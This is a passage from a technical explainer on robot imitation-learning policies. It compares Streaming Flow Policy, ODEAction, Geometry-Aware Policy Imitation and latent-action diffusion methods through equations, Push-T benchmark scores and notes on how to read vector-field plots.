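The first term moves the action along with the demonstration, and the second pulls it back if it strays. The distance from the curve shrinks as e^(−kt). If the first action comes from a Gaussian of width σ₀ around the start of the curve, the samples fill a tube of width σ₀·e^(−kt). The network learns the average of these velocities over all the demonstrations that fit the current action and time.

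Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional actions and two demonstrations, one going left and one going right. The horizontal axis is the action and the vertical axis is time. The sampled paths start close together, then split between the two demonstrations. Every curve in this plot is a motion the robot could carry out, unlike a denoising path for a chunk.

We can calculate the field for a similar case. If the demonstrations are ξ(t) = t and ξ(t) = −t, and both are equally common, the exact field is

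v = (1 + kt)·tanh(a·t/σ²) − k·a

where σ = σ₀·e^(−kt). With σ₀ = 0.1 and k = 5, the arrows near the middle point inwards at first and turn outwards at t ≈ 0.03. The choice therefore happens while the robot is already moving, whereas an ordinary flow policy makes it before executing the first command.

In this example, the velocity at a = 0 is always zero. Jiang and colleagues set the starting noise to zero when they run the policy, which they found worked better. With that setting, as with zero noise in a chunk policy, the exact field would keep the robot between the two routes, while a slightly asymmetric network would send it to the same side each time for the same observation. A plot with sampled starting points can therefore show two modes even though the policy follows only one when it runs. Another version of the method adds a random latent variable, so the same starting action can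 lead to either mode, but this doubles the number of coordinates.

The table gives average Push-T scores, in per cent, for the five best checkpoints of each policy. The policies in the first two score columns receive the simulator's state. One set imitates the pusher's recorded positions, and the other imitates the recorded commands. The policies in the third score column receive images and imitate positions. The time is per action for policies with state inputs.

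| Policy | State, positions | State, commands | Images, positions | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, 100 steps | 92.9 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 40.2 |
| Diffusion Policy, 10 steps | 87.0 | 81.4 | 85.3 | 4.4 |
| Flow matching on chunks | 80.6 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 5.8 |
| Streaming Flow Policy, k = 0 | 84.0 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 3.5 |
| Streaming Flow Policy | 95.1 | 91.7 | 83.9 | 3.5 |

The pull towards the demonstration accounts for about 10 points in each column. The gain in speed is much clearer than the lead over the 100-step diffusion policy, which is small given only 50 test episodes. With images, the diffusion policy was better.

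In the smaller space, the policy reproduces the distribution of actions at each moment, but not necessarily the distribution of whole sequences. Jiang and colleagues show this with two demonstrations, shaped like an S and a Z, that cross halfway. Paths of a smooth one-dimensional field can't cross, so the policy's paths each stay on one side and look like a 3 and its mirror image. At every moment half the actions are on the left and half on the right, as in the demonstrations, but neither sequence matches a recorded one. In a space of whole chunks, S and Z are two separate points, so an exact chunk policy can reproduce both.

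Jiang and colleagues argue that recombining pieces of demonstrations is often useful, particularly when the robot moves slowly and any piece can safely follow any other. Recombining is dangerous when a later action depends on an earlier choice. For example, if a robot can grasp a cup in two ways and each grasp needs a different pour, a policy can produce every grasp and every pour in the right proportions and still pair a grasp with the wrong pour.

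*ODEAction* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of target velocity in large models. With π0.5, replacing chunk prediction with this method raised average success from 96.85 to 98.25 per cent on LIBERO and from 15.28 to 24.72 per cent on EBench, a benchmark of long, precise tasks. With a version of StarVLA, success on 50 RoboTwin tasks rose from 85.7 to 89.4 per cent in the standard scenes.

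These results show that the design works beyond small policies, but they don't show that it keeps several modes. Wang and colleagues start each path from the current action without adding noise. They also train on a tube of constant width, even though the pull in the target velocity would narrow the tube over time. The guarantee that Streaming Flow Policy matches the distribution at each moment therefore doesn't directly apply to their method.

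### Robot trajectories as attractors

Li, Darwiche and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry-Aware Policy Imitation*, also make the robot follow demonstrated curves, but build the field directly from the recordings instead of training a network to predict it. For each demonstration, the robot's velocity is

λ₁·u − λ₂·∇d

where u is the recorded velocity at the nearest point, d is the distance to the demonstration, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. When several demonstrations are close, the policy averages their velocities with weights proportional to exp(−β·d), so a large β favours the nearest one.

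The plotted example has two demonstrations that start together and separate like the arms of a Y. With only the first term, the robot can drift away from both. The second term pulls it back, so each demonstrated curve attracts nearby paths.

This attractor is a path through the robot's workspace, and the robot approaches it by moving. In a chunk policy, the attractor is a complete sequence of commands, and the approach happens in the network before the robot carries out any of them. If the commands are displacements, a robot that starts 2 centimetres to one side and replays a recorded chunk perfectly will stay 2 centimetres to one side. Attraction in chunk space therefore isn't enough to establish Li and colleagues' suggestion that diffusion policies work well because denoising implicitly attracts the robot to the demonstrations.

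In the Y example, the field doesn't change with time, so its streamlines are the robot's actual paths. On Push-T, the distance also depends on the block, and the robot's field changes whenever the block moves. Halfway between the two arms of the Y, the weights are equal and the policy averages the two directions. A large β narrows this region but doesn't remove the midpoint.

On Push-T with state inputs, the method averaged 85.8, versus 82.3 for a 100-step diffusion policy. It took 0.6 milliseconds per decision and needed no training. But Jiang and colleagues report 90.7 or more for a 100-step diffusion policy with state inputs. The two baseline scores differ by more than the method's gain over its own baseline, so we can't rank the two new methods by comparing scores across the papers. The result still adds to the evidence that a good lookup of recorded motions is enough for some tasks.

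### Latent action spaces

Some policies denoise a learned code for the chunk, called a latent action, and then use a decoder to turn it into commands. The code can be larger than the chunk. *Latent Diffusion Policy* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026) encodes 8 commands of 14 numbers each (112 coordinates) as four blocks of 32 (128 coordinates). *VITA* uses codes as large as its image features, which can have 512 coordinates, even though a single Push-T action has only two.

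The gain comes from how the encoder arranges the codes. In Latent Diffusion Policy, the encoder receives both the observation and the chunk, and tends to place codes for the same observation close together. Removing the observation from the encoder's input lowered average success across three tasks from 88.7 to 53.7 per cent. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) also reports that training converged better on codes than on raw actions, and attributes this to a high-dimensional code that aligns the starting and target distributions.

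Zhou and colleagues report 65.7 per cent success on 11 tasks that need careful coordination, compared with 50.1 per cent for DP3, a diffusion policy that works on raw actions. On a broader set of 28 tasks, the lead shrank to one point, 52.9 against 51.9 per cent. The code smooths out small corrections within each block, which hurts precise tasks. Enlarging the code isn't a simple remedy, since doubling its size lowered success on a hammering task from 91 to 56 per cent.

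Small codes can be enough on some benchmarks. In *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026), codes with 8 numbers scored highest on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, at 52.6 per cent compared with 51.6 per cent for codes with 32. The paper still recommends 32 as the best overall compromise. Even eight coordinates are too many to cover with a complete grid.

A plot of codes can look simple because the decoder contains the complicated part. The clearest problem is that distances between codes may not match distances between the decoded actions. VITA's analysis bounds the change in the decoded action between m and L times the change in the code, where m and L are the decoder's smallest and largest local stretching factors. If L is 20 times m, two gaps of equal length in the plot may differ by a factor of 20 in the commands. Two modes with nearby codes can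 also decode to very different motions.

The decoder may fail even on codes that look correct. It is ordinarily trained on codes made from demonstrations, but at run time it receives codes made by integration, which differ slightly. *VITA* reports that a decoder can fail to turn these into meaningful actions, and that joint training can make the codes collapse. It therefore runs the integration during training and penalises errors in the decoded commands. Freezing a previously trained code also worked poorly, which *VITA* attributes to the small amount of action data.

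In Latent Diffusion Policy, the four blocks are at different flow times during sampling. After eight steps, they are at s = 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A snapshot with all four at s = 0.5 would show a field that the policy never uses. The caption should therefore give the flow time of every block.

One can make such a plot useful by decoding every endpoint and colouring it by the robot's resulting motion. One can also add the codes of recorded chunks for the same observation, using a different marker. If a generated code lies next to a recorded one but their decoded motions differ, the fault is probably in the decoder.
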